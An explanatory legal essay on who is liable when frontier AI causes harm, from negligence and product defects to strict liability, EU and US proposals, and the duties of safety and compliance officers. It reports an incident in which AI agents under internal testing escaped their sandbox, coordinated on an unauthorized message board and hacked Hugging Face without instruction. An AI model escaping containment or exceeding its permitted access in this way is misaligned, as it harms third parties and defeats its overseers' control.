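# Who answers when large AI systems cause harm: the liability of developers and the personal duties of their safety and compliance officers

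## What liability and personal duty mean for a company that builds AI

Liability is legal responsibility for harm, and it usually means paying money. An AI system cannot be liable because it owns nothing and is not a legal person. When it causes harm, someone else has to answer for it: the company that trained it, the company that deployed it, the person who gave it the task, or an individual whose job was to prevent the harm.

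Much of the current argument concerns frontier developers, the few companies (OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta among them) that train the most capable general-purpose models. Legislators and scholars disagree about whether these companies should be the first to pay for harm their models cause, and whether named people inside them, especially those in charge of safety and compliance, should have legal obligations of their own. Both disputes use terms from ordinary accident law and company law.

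### From the developer to the injured party

Several parties usually handle a model before it harms anyone. The developer decides what goes into training, how long to test, which safeguards to build in and whether to release the model. It also chooses how to release it, which determines how much control it keeps. A developer that runs the model on its own servers and sells access can watch for abuse and cut off a customer, but it largely gives up both powers if it publishes the model's weights, the numbers that make up the trained model.

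The deployer, which some American bills call the "operator", is the company that builds the model into a service or runs it for its own purposes. It writes the model's standing instructions and decides which accounts, files and tools the model can access and which actions need a person's approval. The user gives the model its task. The third party may never have heard of the others, usually has no contract with them, and controls only its own defences.

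Suppose a travel agency builds a booking assistant on a developer's model. A customer asks for the cheapest room in Lisbon, and the assistant breaks into a hotel's reservation system to get it. The hotel suffers a loss, but it isn't obvious whom it should sue. The developer could perhaps have trained the model better, the agency could have limited the assistant's tools, and the customer asked for nothing wrong.

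Real chains can be longer. Van der Merwe, Ramakrishnan and Anderljung (2024), in *Tort Law and Frontier AI Governance*, also count fine-tuners (who retrain a finished model for a narrower use), makers of tools for AI agents, cloud providers and chip manufacturers among the parties that tort law might reach. Chains can also be shorter. A developer that tests its own model in-house is also its deployer and user, so no other company stands between it and anyone who gets hurt.

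### What the injured party has to prove

The hotel's main way to get compensation is a claim in tort. A tort is a civil wrong, other than breach of contract, for which the injured person can sue. The most common kind is negligence, which means causing harm by failing to take reasonable care. A negligence claim has four elements: duty, breach, causation and damage.

Duty means that the defendant had a legal obligation to take reasonable precautions against harming the claimant. It is seldom hard to establish in cases of physical harm. As van der Merwe and colleagues describe American tort law, everyone has a general duty to take reasonable care not to injure other people or their property, and a company owes that duty to everyone its activities foreseeably put at risk, even without a contract. Breach means that the defendant failed to take that care, which courts judge partly by weighing a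 precaution's cost against the harm it would have prevented. Under strict liability, the claimant does not have to prove breach, because the defendant is liable even if it was careful.

Causation requires that the harm would not have happened without the breach, and that the defendant could have foreseen that kind of harm. The last element, damage, is a loss that courts compensate, such as bodily injury or broken property. Lost revenue alone often does not qualify, because courts restrict negligence claims for purely financial loss. An intrusion into a computer system may cause little besides financial loss.

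Van der Merwe and colleagues use three invented cases to show how these elements might apply to AI. In the first, researchers ask a model under test to write a computer worm, and the worm escapes and damages millions of machines. In the second, a user tells a released model to make money, and it hacks into bank accounts. In the third, a criminal uses a poorly safeguarded model to build a worm. They think the developer is plausibly liable in all three, but the claims are not equally strong. In the third case, a court may treat the criminal's act as an intervening cause that breaks the link between the developer and the harm, if the developer could not have foreseen it. The developer in the first case cannot make that argument, because no outside criminal was involved.

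Proof of causation can also fail simply because the victim does not know whose system did the damage. Van der Merwe and colleagues mention a person who never learns that a thief used an AI model to steal their bank login. Events in July 2026 showed that even a company with its own security staff may not know whose system harmed it.

### The Hugging Face incident

That month OpenAI was testing internally how well several of its models could break into software. The models worked as agents, carrying out long tasks on a computer without a person approving each step, and were supposed to stay cut off from the internet. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), agents got out, looked for answers to their test on other companies' systems, and broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers store and share AI models and data. No person had told them to attack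 anyone, and OpenAI's first statement (2026) described the models as "hyperfocused" on solving the test.

Three outside evaluators, two from the nonprofit METR and one from Redwood Research, spent six days at OpenAI to form their own view. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) describes a hack lasting several days, which the agents coordinated on an unauthorized message board. According to Mint's *OpenAI sued after 700-agent AI swarm hacked Hugging Face*, the evaluators put the number of agents involved at about 700.

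Hugging Face suffered most of the harm. Its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) reported unauthorised access to a limited set of internal datasets and to several credentials. The company had to rebuild the affected machines, replace the credentials and hire forensic specialists, and it reported the incident to law enforcement. It found no tampering with the public models and datasets on its site. The effect on its customers seems to have been small. According to an account reproduced in *More on the OpenAI Agent's Attack on Hugging Face* (Schneier, 2026), the agents accessed five datasets of customer content, all apparently connected with the test. Others were affected less. *Hugging Face drops in-depth hack report, while OpenAI gives us 7 bullets* (Forlini, 2026) reported that the agents had also used the code of a customer of Modal, a cloud company, as a base, and had entered four accounts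 on four other services.

When Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July, it did not know which model had carried it out. OpenAI made the connection on 20 July and announced it the next day. Without that announcement, Hugging Face would have had a strong grievance but would not have known whom to sue.

OpenAI's later findings bear on whether it breached its duty of care. An internal team had seen agents using a message board and reaching the internet in late May, but the leaders who handled a related security problem on 5 July did not understand what the board meant. The company ran this test without the safeguards it applies to its public products or the monitoring it used on much of its other internal work. OpenAI estimates that its present monitoring system would have alerted the security team more than a day before the agents got into Hugging Face. No court has weighed the arguments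 on either side. A claimant would rely heavily on these admissions, though the estimate is for the present system, which may be better than the one OpenAI had in July. The company can also reply that it had tested the enclosure and that the agents escaped through flaws nobody knew about.

### Compensation, penalties and punishment

The lawsuits that followed show the range of orders a court can make. Damages compensate injured parties for their loss, though American courts sometimes add punitive damages for outrageous conduct. The state can collect a regulatory or civil penalty for a broken rule even if nobody was hurt. Criminal punishment requires a prosecutor, proof beyond reasonable doubt and, for most serious offences, a guilty state of mind. A court can fine a company for a crime but can imprison only people. Courts can also issue an injunction, an order to do something or stop doing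 it, which may matter more to a developer than having to pay money.

Hugging Face itself had taken no legal action when Punto Informatico published *Attacco contro Hugging Face*, an Italian report, around the start of October. The report also covers a suit by the nonprofit Legal Advocates for Safe Science & Technology, which accuses OpenAI of violating California's computer-access law. The nonprofit seeks an injunction and legal costs but no damages. OpenAI calls the suit meritless.

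California's attorney general sued OpenAI on 16 November, alleging unfair competition and a public nuisance, which is a wrong against the whole community. CBS News' *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack* quotes him calling the attack "the predictable result" of a culture that put growth ahead of safety. OpenAI responds that the suit singles it out over a problem that every major laboratory has found. According to IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures*, the state wants injunctions, the return of money gained through unfair competition, the surrender of profits and a penalty of $2,500 per violation from each defendant. According to the complaint, OpenAI reported losing control of agents more than 80 times during testing. If a court counted 80 episodes as one violation each, the penalty would be $200,000 per defendant, which is trivial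 for a company of this size. But a court could find many more violations, for example by counting each misleading statement to the public, and the injunctions and surrendered profits could cost much more.

As reported, neither suit would pay Hugging Face for its losses. This is a general limit of public enforcement, which can change a company's conduct without compensating the victim.

Criminal law is poorly suited to this kind of event. Paul Ohm, a law professor at Georgetown University, told a Senate subcommittee that hacking laws may be hard to apply because prosecutors often have to prove intent, a standard written for human offenders (Roll Call, *Senators debate liability for ‘rogue’ AI agents*, 2026). The agents had no intent that a criminal court would recognise, and the people who ran the test did not mean it to reach Hugging Face.

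### The company and the people in it

A company is a legal person separate from everyone who owns it, runs it or works for it. It owns property, signs contracts and owes debts in its own name. The House of Lords, then Britain's highest court, settled this in 1897 in the case of Aron Salomon, a bootmaker who had turned his business into a company and held nearly all the shares. When the company failed, its creditors could not make him pay its debts.

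Limited liability protects a company's shareholders. If a court orders the company to pay more than it has, they can lose what they invested, but ordinarily no more. A parent company that holds a subsidiary's shares has the same protection, so it matters which entity a claimant sues. California has named two entities, OpenAI Foundation and OpenAI Group PBC.

The protection covers people only in their role as owners, so a person who commits a wrong is still liable for it. A delivery driver who carelessly runs over a pedestrian while at work is liable for the injury, and his employer normally is too. The pedestrian usually pursues the employer because it has money and insurance, so the driver's own liability seldom attracts notice. The same principle applies to someone with a senior title, although holding the title is not itself a wrong. Florida's attorney general has sued both OpenAI and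 its chief executive, Sam Altman, according to National Law Review's *OpenAI Sued for AI Agent Hacks*. Naming Altman in the complaint does not settle whether he did anything for which he is personally liable.

Four kinds of people are likely to be involved in such disputes. Directors act together, by vote, as the company's board. They appoint the chief executive, approve the largest decisions and oversee management. Executives run the company from day to day and control budgets, staff and release dates. A safety officer judges whether a model is safe enough to train, use or release, and may have the power to stop those steps or only to advise against them. A compliance officer makes sure the company meets its legal duties and published commitments, and may sign its compliance reports. The safety and compliance jobs are easy to confuse, but they differ because a model can meet every rule the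 compliance officer checks and still be dangerous.

In practice, a chief executive usually also sits on the board, and a committee may do a safety officer's work. OpenAI, for example, said that its review of the July incident would go to a Safety and Security Committee and a Safety Advisory Group.

Having one of these jobs, owing a legal duty and being personally liable for breaching it are three different things. Since the incident, OpenAI has expected the staff who answer its most severe monitoring alerts to pause the flagged activity if they cannot establish within 30 minutes that the alarm is false. An employee who does not do so has failed at a task her employer set, and the employer can discipline or dismiss her. She has breached a legal duty only if the law required her to act, and it then matters whether she owed that duty to the company, to a regulator or to the firm whose systems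 the agent entered.

An officer is personally liable when damages, a fine, a professional ban or a criminal penalty falls on her and not only on the company. A statute can give her a duty and still penalise only the company when she neglects it. Even when she is liable, she may pay nothing herself, because her employer may have promised to cover her legal costs and any damages (indemnification).

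### A worked case

In a hypothetical case, a frontier developer is testing an AI agent in-house when the agent enters an outside firm's systems and causes a loss of $40 million. A precaution costing $1 million would have cut the chance of this from 10% to 1%. The safety officer had asked for the precaution in writing, and the chief executive refused. The compliance officer signed a report stating that all controls were in place.

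The precaution would have cut the expected loss from $4 million, a tenth of $40 million, to $400,000. By skipping it, the chief executive saved $1 million and exposed outsiders to an extra $3.6 million of expected loss.

The hypothetical case resembles the Hugging Face incident in its setting but is not an account of it. In its published summary, OpenAI describes warning signs whose importance the responsible leaders had not understood, and mentions no written request for a precaution and no refusal. The refusal makes the hypothetical case starker, because someone with authority knew of the danger, knew what reducing it would cost and declined to pay.

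It is unclear whether the board saw the safety officer's request, whether the compliance officer knew of the refusal or just signed what colleagues gave him, and whether the report went to a regulator or stayed in the company's files. The $40 million could be destroyed data, lost sales or cleanup costs, which courts treat differently. These gaps do not prevent the outside firm from suing the developer, which ran the test alone and has no deployer or user to blame. In an ordinary negligence claim, the firm would have to show that going ahead without the precaution was unreasonable.

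## Negligence and product defects: what must be proved against a developer

American judges have a rough formula for deciding whether a defendant should have taken a precaution. Learned Hand, a federal appeals judge, set it out in *United States v. Carroll Towing* (1947), a case about a barge that broke loose in New York Harbor and sank while the man in charge of it was ashore. Hand compared the burden of a precaution (B) with the probability of the accident (P) multiplied by the loss it would cause (L). A defendant is negligent if it leaves out a precaution that costs less than the expected loss the precaution would have prevented. Most precautions reduce a risk without removing it, so the useful version of the test is:

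B < (reduction in P) × L

In the worked case, the precaution would have cost $1 million (B) and prevented $3.6 million of expected loss, so the developer was negligent. The same would be true at any cost below $3.6 million.

The result depends heavily on the probability. If the developer's expert persuades the jury that the chance of an intrusion was only 2%, and that the precaution would have removed nine-tenths of it, the expected saving falls to $720,000 and the developer was entitled to refuse. The precaution breaks even at a starting probability of about 2.8%. Nobody can measure a new model's chance of escape that precisely, so the safety officer's written request may matter more than the arithmetic. It is evidence of what people in the company believed before the accident, the relevant time for judging negligence.

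Even if the developer was negligent under the Hand test, the firm must also show that the precaution would more likely than not have stopped this intrusion. Out of 100 such tests, ten would end in an intrusion without the precaution and only one with it, so there is a 90% chance that it would have prevented this intrusion, which is easily enough. But suppose the precaution had cut the probability only from 10% to 6%. Leaving it out would still have been negligent, because it would have saved $1.6 million of expected loss for $1 million. But the chance that it would have prevented this intrusion would be only 40%, and the firm would normally lose. Many safeguards for AI agents are probably partial in this way. American courts that relax the more-likely-than-not rule have mostly done so for patients whose doctors missed a diagnosis.

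### Custom, standards and statutes

Juries rarely hear the formula. Judges usually tell them to decide what a reasonably careful company would have done, and lawyers argue the point with evidence about the industry, published standards and statutes.

A developer that skips a test all its competitors run is in a weak position. Courts generally treat a failure to follow safety standards and customs as strong evidence of negligence, according to van der Merwe and colleagues. Following custom is weaker evidence of reasonable care. In *The T. J. Hooper* (1932), Hand's court held the owner of two tugs responsible for cargo lost in a storm because the tugs had no working radio receivers to pick up weather warnings. Most tugs at the time had none either.

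*Catastrophic Liability* (Kierans, Rittichier and colleagues, 2025) uses the tugboat case to argue that voluntary AI standards already have legal force. Its main example is the AI Risk Management Framework of the U.S. National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). The framework's supplement on generative AI suggests that developers plan how to halt the development or deployment of a system that poses unacceptable risk. Frontier developers have publicly acknowledged catastrophic risks, and several have pledged to work towards shared standards of this kind. A court could therefore regard a halting plan as reasonable practice even if few companies have one, and the paper concludes that many developers may already be in breach.

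The argument is sound as far as evidence goes, but it concludes too quickly that the developer was in breach. NIST tells organisations to use the framework as best suits their needs, and a developer would quote that passage to the jury. Kierans and colleagues also base their claim that many companies had no such plan on a 2024 assessment. Most importantly, a missing plan creates liability only if having one would have prevented the harm. In the worked case the claimant has better evidence than a general framework, because the safety officer asked for a specific precaution and the chief executive refused it.

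Breaking a statute can be worse for a defendant than ignoring a standard. Van der Merwe and colleagues explain that courts often treat a violation as strong or even conclusive evidence of negligence if the legislature meant the statute to protect people against the kind of harm that occurred. State safety laws for frontier developers could therefore matter in private suits, unless the legislature has ruled that out. Compliance usually helps a defendant but does not protect it completely.

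### Three kinds of product defect

Product liability directs attention from the company's conduct to the condition of what it sold. American law recognises three kinds of defect.

- A **manufacturing defect** is a departure from the product's intended design, such as a bottle with a crack in it. The maker is liable even if it took all possible care.
- A **design defect** is a danger in the design itself. In many states the claimant has to show that a reasonable alternative design would have reduced the foreseeable risk, and that leaving it out made the product not reasonably safe. Some states ask instead, or as well, whether the product was as safe as an ordinary consumer would expect.
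- A **failure to warn** is the absence of reasonable instructions or warnings about a foreseeable risk.

Design and warning claims resemble negligence claims, even though they are often called strict liability claims, because the jury still has to decide what was foreseeable and reasonable. A claimant might propose an alternative design in which an AI agent asks permission before using a password. The claimant would then have to argue about cost and lost usefulness, much as under the Hand test.

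Manufacturing defects are harder to apply to AI. Every copy of a model has the same weights, so one copy can't be defective while the rest are sound. A claimant could argue that the whole model departs from its intended design, for example because it fulfills requests the developer meant it to refuse. In *St. Clair v. X.AI*, a woman is suing over sexually explicit images of her that users made with a chatbot. According to Barnes & Thornburg's *How Will Courts Address Potential Liability Against AI Companies?* (2026), her complaint pleads all three kinds of defect along with negligence, and names the chatbot's maker but none of the users.

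Product liability usually applies only to products that a company has sold or otherwise distributed. This could exclude both the worked case, in which the developer was testing its own agent, and the Hugging Face incident. *It Wasn't Me, It Was My AI Agent* (2026), an analysis by the law firm Dickinson Wright, reports that an internal-only research model was mainly responsible for that attack. A firm injured by a model that nobody outside the developer could buy will probably have to rely on negligence.

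### Whether a model or chatbot is a product

Even for models on sale, it is disputed whether product liability applies. The doctrine developed for physical goods, and developers argue that they supply software or a service. In 2024, van der Merwe and colleagues found few decisions on whether software is a product, and most held that it is not unless it is part of a physical product.

A second argument is that a chatbot produces words, and that courts do not treat ideas as products. In *Winter v. G.P. Putnam's Sons* (1991), two people became seriously ill after relying on an encyclopedia of mushrooms, and a federal appeals court refused to hold the publisher strictly liable for the book's contents. If a chatbot's answer is like a page of that encyclopedia, a person harmed by the answer could not hold the developer strictly liable either.

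The leading ruling against these arguments is *Garcia v. Character Technologies*. Megan Garcia's 14-year-old son, Sewell Setzer III, killed himself in February 2024 after months of conversations with chatbots on the company's Character.AI app. She sued the company and Google in federal court in Florida, arguing among other things that the app was defective because it lacked safeguards for children. In May 2025 Judge Anne Conway let most of the case go ahead. According to the website AI Standard of Care, the claims for product liability, negligence, wrongful death and deceptive trade practices survived, and only the claim for intentional infliction of emotional distress failed. Conway treated the app as a product for claims about defects in the app, but not for claims about the ideas expressed in it. She also declined, at that stage, to hold that the chatbot's output was constitutionally protected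 speech.

The ruling was preliminary. A judge deciding a motion to dismiss assumes that the claimant's allegations are true, so Conway did not decide whether the app was defective or had caused the death. The parties agreed to settle in January 2026, leaving only a trial judge's order that other courts do not have to follow. The order also concerned an app, not a general-purpose model that a developer supplies to other companies. Conway's distinction may nevertheless suit claims about AI agents well, because an agent that breaks into a server has done more than express an idea.

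*Raine v. OpenAI* involves similar claims against a frontier developer. Matthew and Maria Raine sued in a California state court in August 2025 over the suicide of their 16-year-old son, Adam. They allege that ChatGPT gave him information about suicide methods and discouraged him from confiding in his family, and that OpenAI rushed safety testing of the model he used. The claims against the company include defective design, failure to warn, negligence, unfair business practices and wrongful death. In its answer, OpenAI denied causing the death. It said that ChatGPT had directed Adam to seek help more than 100 times and that he had broken its terms of use, including a rule against bypassing its safeguards.

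These arguments bear on different elements of the claim. The repeated referrals to help are evidence that the company took care. The breach of the terms is an argument about misuse, which is strongest if the misuse was unforeseeable, and that is hard to argue when a teenager was using a popular chatbot. The Raines have to prove that a safer design would probably have changed what happened to their son.

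Axios' *Making companies liable could rein in runaway AI* (2026) counted a dozen suits in August accusing OpenAI of contributing to wrongful deaths, mental distress or a public nuisance. Ryan Clarkson, a lawyer whose firm has sued several AI companies, told Axios that existing consumer-protection and product-liability law can do much of what is needed without new statutes. The cases so far don't show whether he is right. Bexis (2025), writing on a drug and device litigation blog, noted in December that no court had yet decided liability in the chatbot cases. Schonander and MacCarthy's *Congress Should Pass AI Law to Reassure the Public* (2026) reported that, as of June 2026, defamation and wrongful-death suits against AI companies were still under way and one had settled.

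Section 230, the 1996 statute that protects websites from liability for what their users post, is probably not a serious obstacle. Schonander and MacCarthy describe general agreement that it does not cover companies providing generative AI, because their models produce at least part of the content.

UIC Law Library's *AI as a Product* suggests that it is also hard to say which design a court should examine, because a chatbot that was safe at launch may become harmful after taking in new data. This is less of a problem for most current models, whose weights change only when the developer releases a new version. A court can examine the version that was running when the harm occurred, provided the developer has kept it.

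### Evidence that only the developer has

A claimant needs test results, incident logs and internal messages, and the developer has nearly all of them. American courts can order a defendant to hand over documents before trial, but normally only after the claimant has filed a complaint detailed enough to survive dismissal. A victim who knows only that an agent entered its network may have trouble writing such a complaint.

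Even when the injured person knows which system was involved, the fault can be hard to locate. Kierans and colleagues give the example of hospitals, where a doctor reviews an AI system's recommendation before acting on it. If the patient is harmed, a court may struggle to tell whether the doctor made a mistake or the system malfunctioned, even though the system had a narrow purpose and a person supervised it.

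Kierans and colleagues propose that developers document their decisions throughout development. Before training, a developer would record the model's intended capabilities and a risk assessment. It would then record any unexpected capabilities it discovers and its reasons for each decision to accept a risk. For each major release it would write a safety case, a structured argument, supported by evidence, that the system is safe enough. Kierans and colleagues borrow much of this from nuclear power and aviation software, and argue that it benefits careful developers because they can prove their care.

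A careless developer has the opposite incentive. The chief executive in the worked case would have been in a stronger position in court if the safety officer had made her request in a corridor conversation. Ramakrishnan, writing in the *Yale Journal on Regulation*, expects the threat of liability to discourage frontier developers from investigating and disclosing poorly understood risks. He finds this especially worrying because society depends on these companies to discover them.

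The Future of Life Institute's *Frontier AI Product Liability Act*, a model bill for state legislatures, contains a partial remedy. The institute is a nonprofit that campaigns on the dangers of advanced AI. The bill would require developers to keep, for at least six years after a model's deployment or release, logs, test results, incident reports and records of who could shut the model down. If a developer could not produce them, the court could infer that the missing records would have counted against it, so not writing things down would be risky too. The rule would do less about a developer that avoids running a test because the results might be alarming, but the bill would also require courts to consider whether the testing was adequate.

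### Behaviour that nobody predicted

Developers do not program a model's behaviour line by line, and trained models do things their makers did not expect. A defendant can therefore argue that it could not have foreseen what the model did.

The argument is weaker than it looks, because a defendant generally needs only to have been able to foresee the kind of harm, not exactly how it would happen. A developer testing how well agents can break into software can foresee that they may break into the wrong software, even if it cannot predict how. Herbosch (2025), in *Liability for AI Agents*, disputes the common assumption that AI's unpredictability defeats causation. Each publicised incident also makes the next one easier to foresee, so after July 2026 a frontier developer would have great difficulty persuading a jury that it could not have foreseen an agent escaping from a test.

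California has barred one version of the defence. Under Assembly Bill 316, in force since 1 January 2026, defendants that developed, modified or used an AI system may not argue that the AI caused the harm autonomously. That argument was never very promising, because an AI system is not a legal person. Defendants can still contest causation, argue that someone else was at fault, or contest foreseeability by arguing that no reasonable developer would have expected this kind of harm.

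The Future of Life Institute's model bill goes further. It would rule out the defence that a model acted unexpectedly or contrary to its design, and would treat harmful outputs as the model's product whether or not anyone foresaw the specific output. LawAI, a research institute, recommends that Congress create a duty to test for emergent capabilities, meaning abilities that appear in training without anyone aiming for them. That approach seems more useful to a negligence claimant, because a developer with a duty to look for a capability cannot easily excuse itself by saying it never found it.

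### Crimes committed by users

A user's crime usually counts as an intervening cause only if the developer could not have foreseen it. This favours claimants because AI companies have warned that criminals may use their models for cyberattacks and other serious harm.

Foreseeability may not be enough to make a developer liable, however. Van der Merwe and colleagues note that some courts have protected gun manufacturers from suits over foreseeable shootings, partly because they thought such liability socially undesirable or hard to administer. States disagree about guns and may well disagree about AI, so a developer could be liable for a user's attack in one state but not in another.

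Kierans and colleagues prefer the rule for nuclear operators, who remain liable for harm caused by third parties if they failed to take adequate security measures. The comparison fits a developer that lets thieves steal its model's weights better than one whose paying customer misuses a chatbot, because nuclear operators do not sell the public access to their reactors.

### Contract terms

Developers often use contracts to shift responsibility to their customers. Dickinson Wright describes a large provider whose updated commercial terms make the business customer "solely responsible" for the AI's mistakes.

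A contract generally binds only those who agreed to it. The hotel whose reservation system the travel agency's assistant broke into never accepted the developer's terms, so those terms cannot stop the hotel from suing the developer. They may still allow the developer to recover from the agency what it pays the hotel. The terms matter more directly when the injured person is a customer or user, who may have agreed to a cap on damages or to private arbitration instead of court.

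The main American proposals would restrict such clauses. The *AI LEAD Act* (2025), a bill from U.S. Senators Dick Durbin and Josh Hawley, would apply product-liability rules to AI nationwide. It would make clauses unenforceable if they waive a claimant's rights, bar a forum or procedure, or "unreasonably" limit liability. The Future of Life Institute's model bill would also cancel any promise by a customer to reimburse a frontier developer for liability under the bill.

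### Losses that are only financial

The outside firm's biggest problem may be that its loss is purely financial. Courts have long feared endless negligence claims for such losses, because one accident can cost thousands of businesses money without damaging their property. In the *Southern California Gas Leak Cases* (2019), local businesses sued a gas company for trade they lost when a months-long leak drove many residents from a Los Angeles neighbourhood. California's highest court refused to let them recover those losses in negligence.

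The outside firm has a better case than those businesses because the agent entered the firm's own systems, but its claim will depend on what makes up the $40 million. If the agent destroyed equipment, that is property damage. Whether deleted data counts is less certain, because courts have disagreed about whether data is property. Lost sales and the cost of investigating the intrusion look most like the financial loss that courts exclude. If $30 million of the total were lost sales, the firm could prove duty, breach and causation and still recover only a quarter of its loss.

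The AI LEAD Act would change this by counting "financial or reputational injury" as harm. The Future of Life Institute's model bill does not define recoverable losses and would presumably leave each state's ordinary rule in place.

### The European Union's directive

Directive 2024/2853, the European Union's revised product liability law, settles several points that American courts are still debating. It covers products that companies place on the market or put into service after 9 December 2026. Like the 1985 directive it replaces, it makes a manufacturer liable for a defect without proof that the manufacturer was careless. It expressly includes software, and therefore AI systems, whether customers install them or use them over the internet. It exempts free and open-source software supplied outside a commercial activity.

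Its rules on evidence help claimants considerably. Once a claimant has shown that the claim is plausible, a court can order the manufacturer to disclose relevant evidence. If the manufacturer does not comply, the court presumes that the product was defective. It makes the same presumption if the product broke mandatory safety rules meant to prevent that kind of damage, or if it obviously malfunctioned in foreseeable use. Where technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult, the claimant need only show that a defect, or its link to the damage, is likely, and the court will presume it. The manufacturer can rebut all these presumptions. It can also usually avoid liability by proving that the scientific knowledge of the time could not have revealed the defect.

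The directive protects only natural persons. They can claim for death, injury (including medically recognised psychological harm), damaged property and lost data, but not for business data or property they use exclusively for business. A European family in the Raines' position could therefore use it, but a company such as Hugging Face could not.

The European Commission proposed a second law in 2022, the AI Liability Directive, to help people and companies bring fault-based claims. For high-risk AI systems, it would have let courts order defendants to disclose documents and presume a breach of duty if they refused. The Commission dropped the proposal in 2025. Kierans and colleagues consider it unclear whether claimants will now get these documents, since the EU's AI Act gives access to regulators but not to victims. A business suing for negligence must rely on the national law of the country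 where it sues.

### What the American proposals would change

The AI LEAD Act would give claimants four ways to hold a developer liable: careless design, inadequate warnings, a broken express promise about the product, and a defective condition that makes the product unreasonably dangerous. Bexis observes that the bill leaves out a separate claim for manufacturing defects. The omission may matter little, because the bill's definition of "design" includes "unexpected skills or behaviors that appear" in the system, so a flaw that nobody intended would count as part of the design.

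For design claims, the bill keeps the requirement that the claimant show a reasonable alternative design, except where the design is "manifestly unreasonable". It would also let the court infer a defect from the circumstances if the incident is of a kind that ordinarily results from a defect and did not result solely from other causes. This might help someone whose data an agent deleted but who cannot explain what went wrong inside the model. However, the bill attaches these rules to the negligence route, so it is unclear whether a claimant alleging an unreasonably dangerous product would need to show an alternative design.

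The Future of Life Institute's model bill keeps each state's tests for defects and adds factors for courts to consider. One is whether a person could genuinely understand, direct and override the model in time to prevent the harm. A stop button that nobody could realistically press in time would not protect the developer. The bill treats the frontier developer as the manufacturer unless the developer proves that someone else substantially altered the model and that the change caused the harm.

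| What the claimant faces | Ordinary American law | AI LEAD Act | Future of Life Institute's model bill | EU directive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Showing that AI is a product | Disputed | No need | No need for frontier models | No need for software |
| Showing a design defect | Often needs a reasonable alternative design | Same, with an exception for manifestly unreasonable designs; court may infer a defect | State tests, with added factors; missing records count against the developer | Court may presume a defect |
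| Unexpected behaviour | Developer may argue that the harm was unforeseeable | Counts as part of the design, but risks must still be foreseeable | No defence | Developer may argue that science could not have revealed the defect |
| Purely financial loss | Usually excluded | Included | Left to state law | Excluded |
| Who can sue | Anyone injured, including companies | Individuals and attorneys general | Left to state law | Natural persons |

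The last row shows a gap in the AI LEAD Act. Its headings refer to harm to a "business or consumer", and its definition of a claimant is wide enough to include companies. But the clause that creates the right to sue lists only individuals, classes of individuals and attorneys general. Read literally, it gives the outside firm no claim of its own. The design rules also refer to the product's condition at the time of "sale or distribution", which fits an in-house test badly. The Senate Judiciary Committee's *Section by Section* explains that the bill would cover any suit begun after enactment, even over earlier harm, but Hugging Face would still face the same two problems. Congress could fix both with a few words, but as drafted the bill is mainly a consumer-protection measure. Barnes & Thornburg's *Proposed Senate Bill Could Bring Sweeping Changes To AI Liability* (2026) describes similar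 liability rules in Senator Marsha Blackburn's discussion draft of March 2026.

Representative Lori Trahan's CLAIM Act, which she released as a draft on 7 October 2026, is aimed more directly at people in the outside firm's position. *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal* (Wu, 2026) reports that the bill would clarify developers' liability for harm their agents cause and make it easier for third parties to sue. In the worked case, easier proof of breach would add little to the safety officer's written request. It would help the firm much more to have a right to recover financial loss and access to the developer's records before filing suit.

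Such proposals have better prospects than they had in 2025. Democrats won control of both houses of Congress in the November midterms and are preparing bills on AI testing and company liability, according to EconoTimes' *Democrats Prepare AI Bills on Testing, Consumer Safeguards and Liability* (2026). President Trump, who has repeatedly rejected further AI regulation, could still veto these bills.

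## Strict liability: paying for harm without proof of fault

Strict liability spares the claimant from proving that the developer was careless, which is much of the difficulty in a negligence claim.

American courts apply strict liability to activities they call abnormally dangerous or, in older cases, ultrahazardous. Blasting with explosives is the standard example, because a contractor can calculate the charge correctly, clear the site and still throw rock through a neighbour's roof. In *Dyer v. Maine Drilling & Blasting* (2009), homeowners sued a contractor over damage to their house after blasting nearby. Maine had required proof of negligence for blasting damage until its highest court adopted strict liability in this case. The homeowners had not yet won, because strict liability still requires claimants to prove causation and the two sides disagreed about whether the blasting had caused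 the damage.

### The worked case under strict liability

If strict liability applied to the worked case, the chief executive's refusal would not affect whether the developer owed compensation, though it could still support punitive damages. The outside firm would have to prove that the agent caused a loss of a kind the rule covers, but not that the missing precaution would have stopped the agent. A negligence claim requires that second proof, and fails for lack of it if the precaution cuts the risk only from 10% to 6%.

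Suppose the chief executive had paid for the $1 million precaution and the agent got out anyway, as it would in one test out of 100. Because the developer took reasonable care, a negligence claim would probably fail, and the harmed firm would bear the $40 million loss. Under strict liability, the developer would have to pay for that loss despite having taken care.

The table shows the developer's average cost per test, including the precaution and any damages. It assumes that every victim sues and recovers the full loss.

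| The developer's choice | Negligence, if the court judges care correctly | Negligence, if the court wrongly excuses the refusal | Strict liability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Skips the precaution | $4 million | Nothing | $4 million |
| Takes the precaution | $1 million | $1 million | $1.4 million |

If courts judge care correctly, the precaution is worth buying under both rules. But if a jury believes the developer's expert, who puts the chance of an intrusion at 2%, the developer saves $1 million under negligence by skipping the precaution. Under strict liability, the jury's view of the precaution doesn't matter.

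The rules also differ in who bears the $400,000 of expected loss that remains after the precaution. It falls on outsiders under negligence and on the developer under strict liability. This can determine whether the developer runs the test. If the test is worth $1.2 million to the developer, it will run the test at a cost of $1 million under negligence, but not at $1.4 million under strict liability.

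### Whether frontier AI is abnormally dangerous

State courts often begin with the Restatement of Torts, a summary of American case law by the American Law Institute, a private body of judges, lawyers and scholars. The Restatement is not binding until a court adopts it. Under section 20 of the third Restatement, an activity is abnormally dangerous if it creates a foreseeable and highly significant risk of physical harm even when everyone involved takes reasonable care, and if it is not in common usage.

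Some states, including Maine, use the second Restatement's longer list of factors, which Sykes (2007) quotes in *Strict Liability versus Negligence*. The list includes the likelihood that any harm will be great, whether the activity suits its location, and the activity's value to the community. The third Restatement dropped the last of these factors.

Training a frontier model easily meets the condition about common usage because, as Gabriel Weil, a law professor at Touro University, points out, almost nobody has the computing power it needs. The condition about risk is harder to meet, because calculations in a data centre injure nobody until the model acts or someone else gets hold of it. A court could treat training as one stage of a larger dangerous activity, much as drilling holes for dynamite is a stage of blasting, but the claimant would then in effect be suing over the later stage.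 Training in which an agent practises with real tools is more like internal use.

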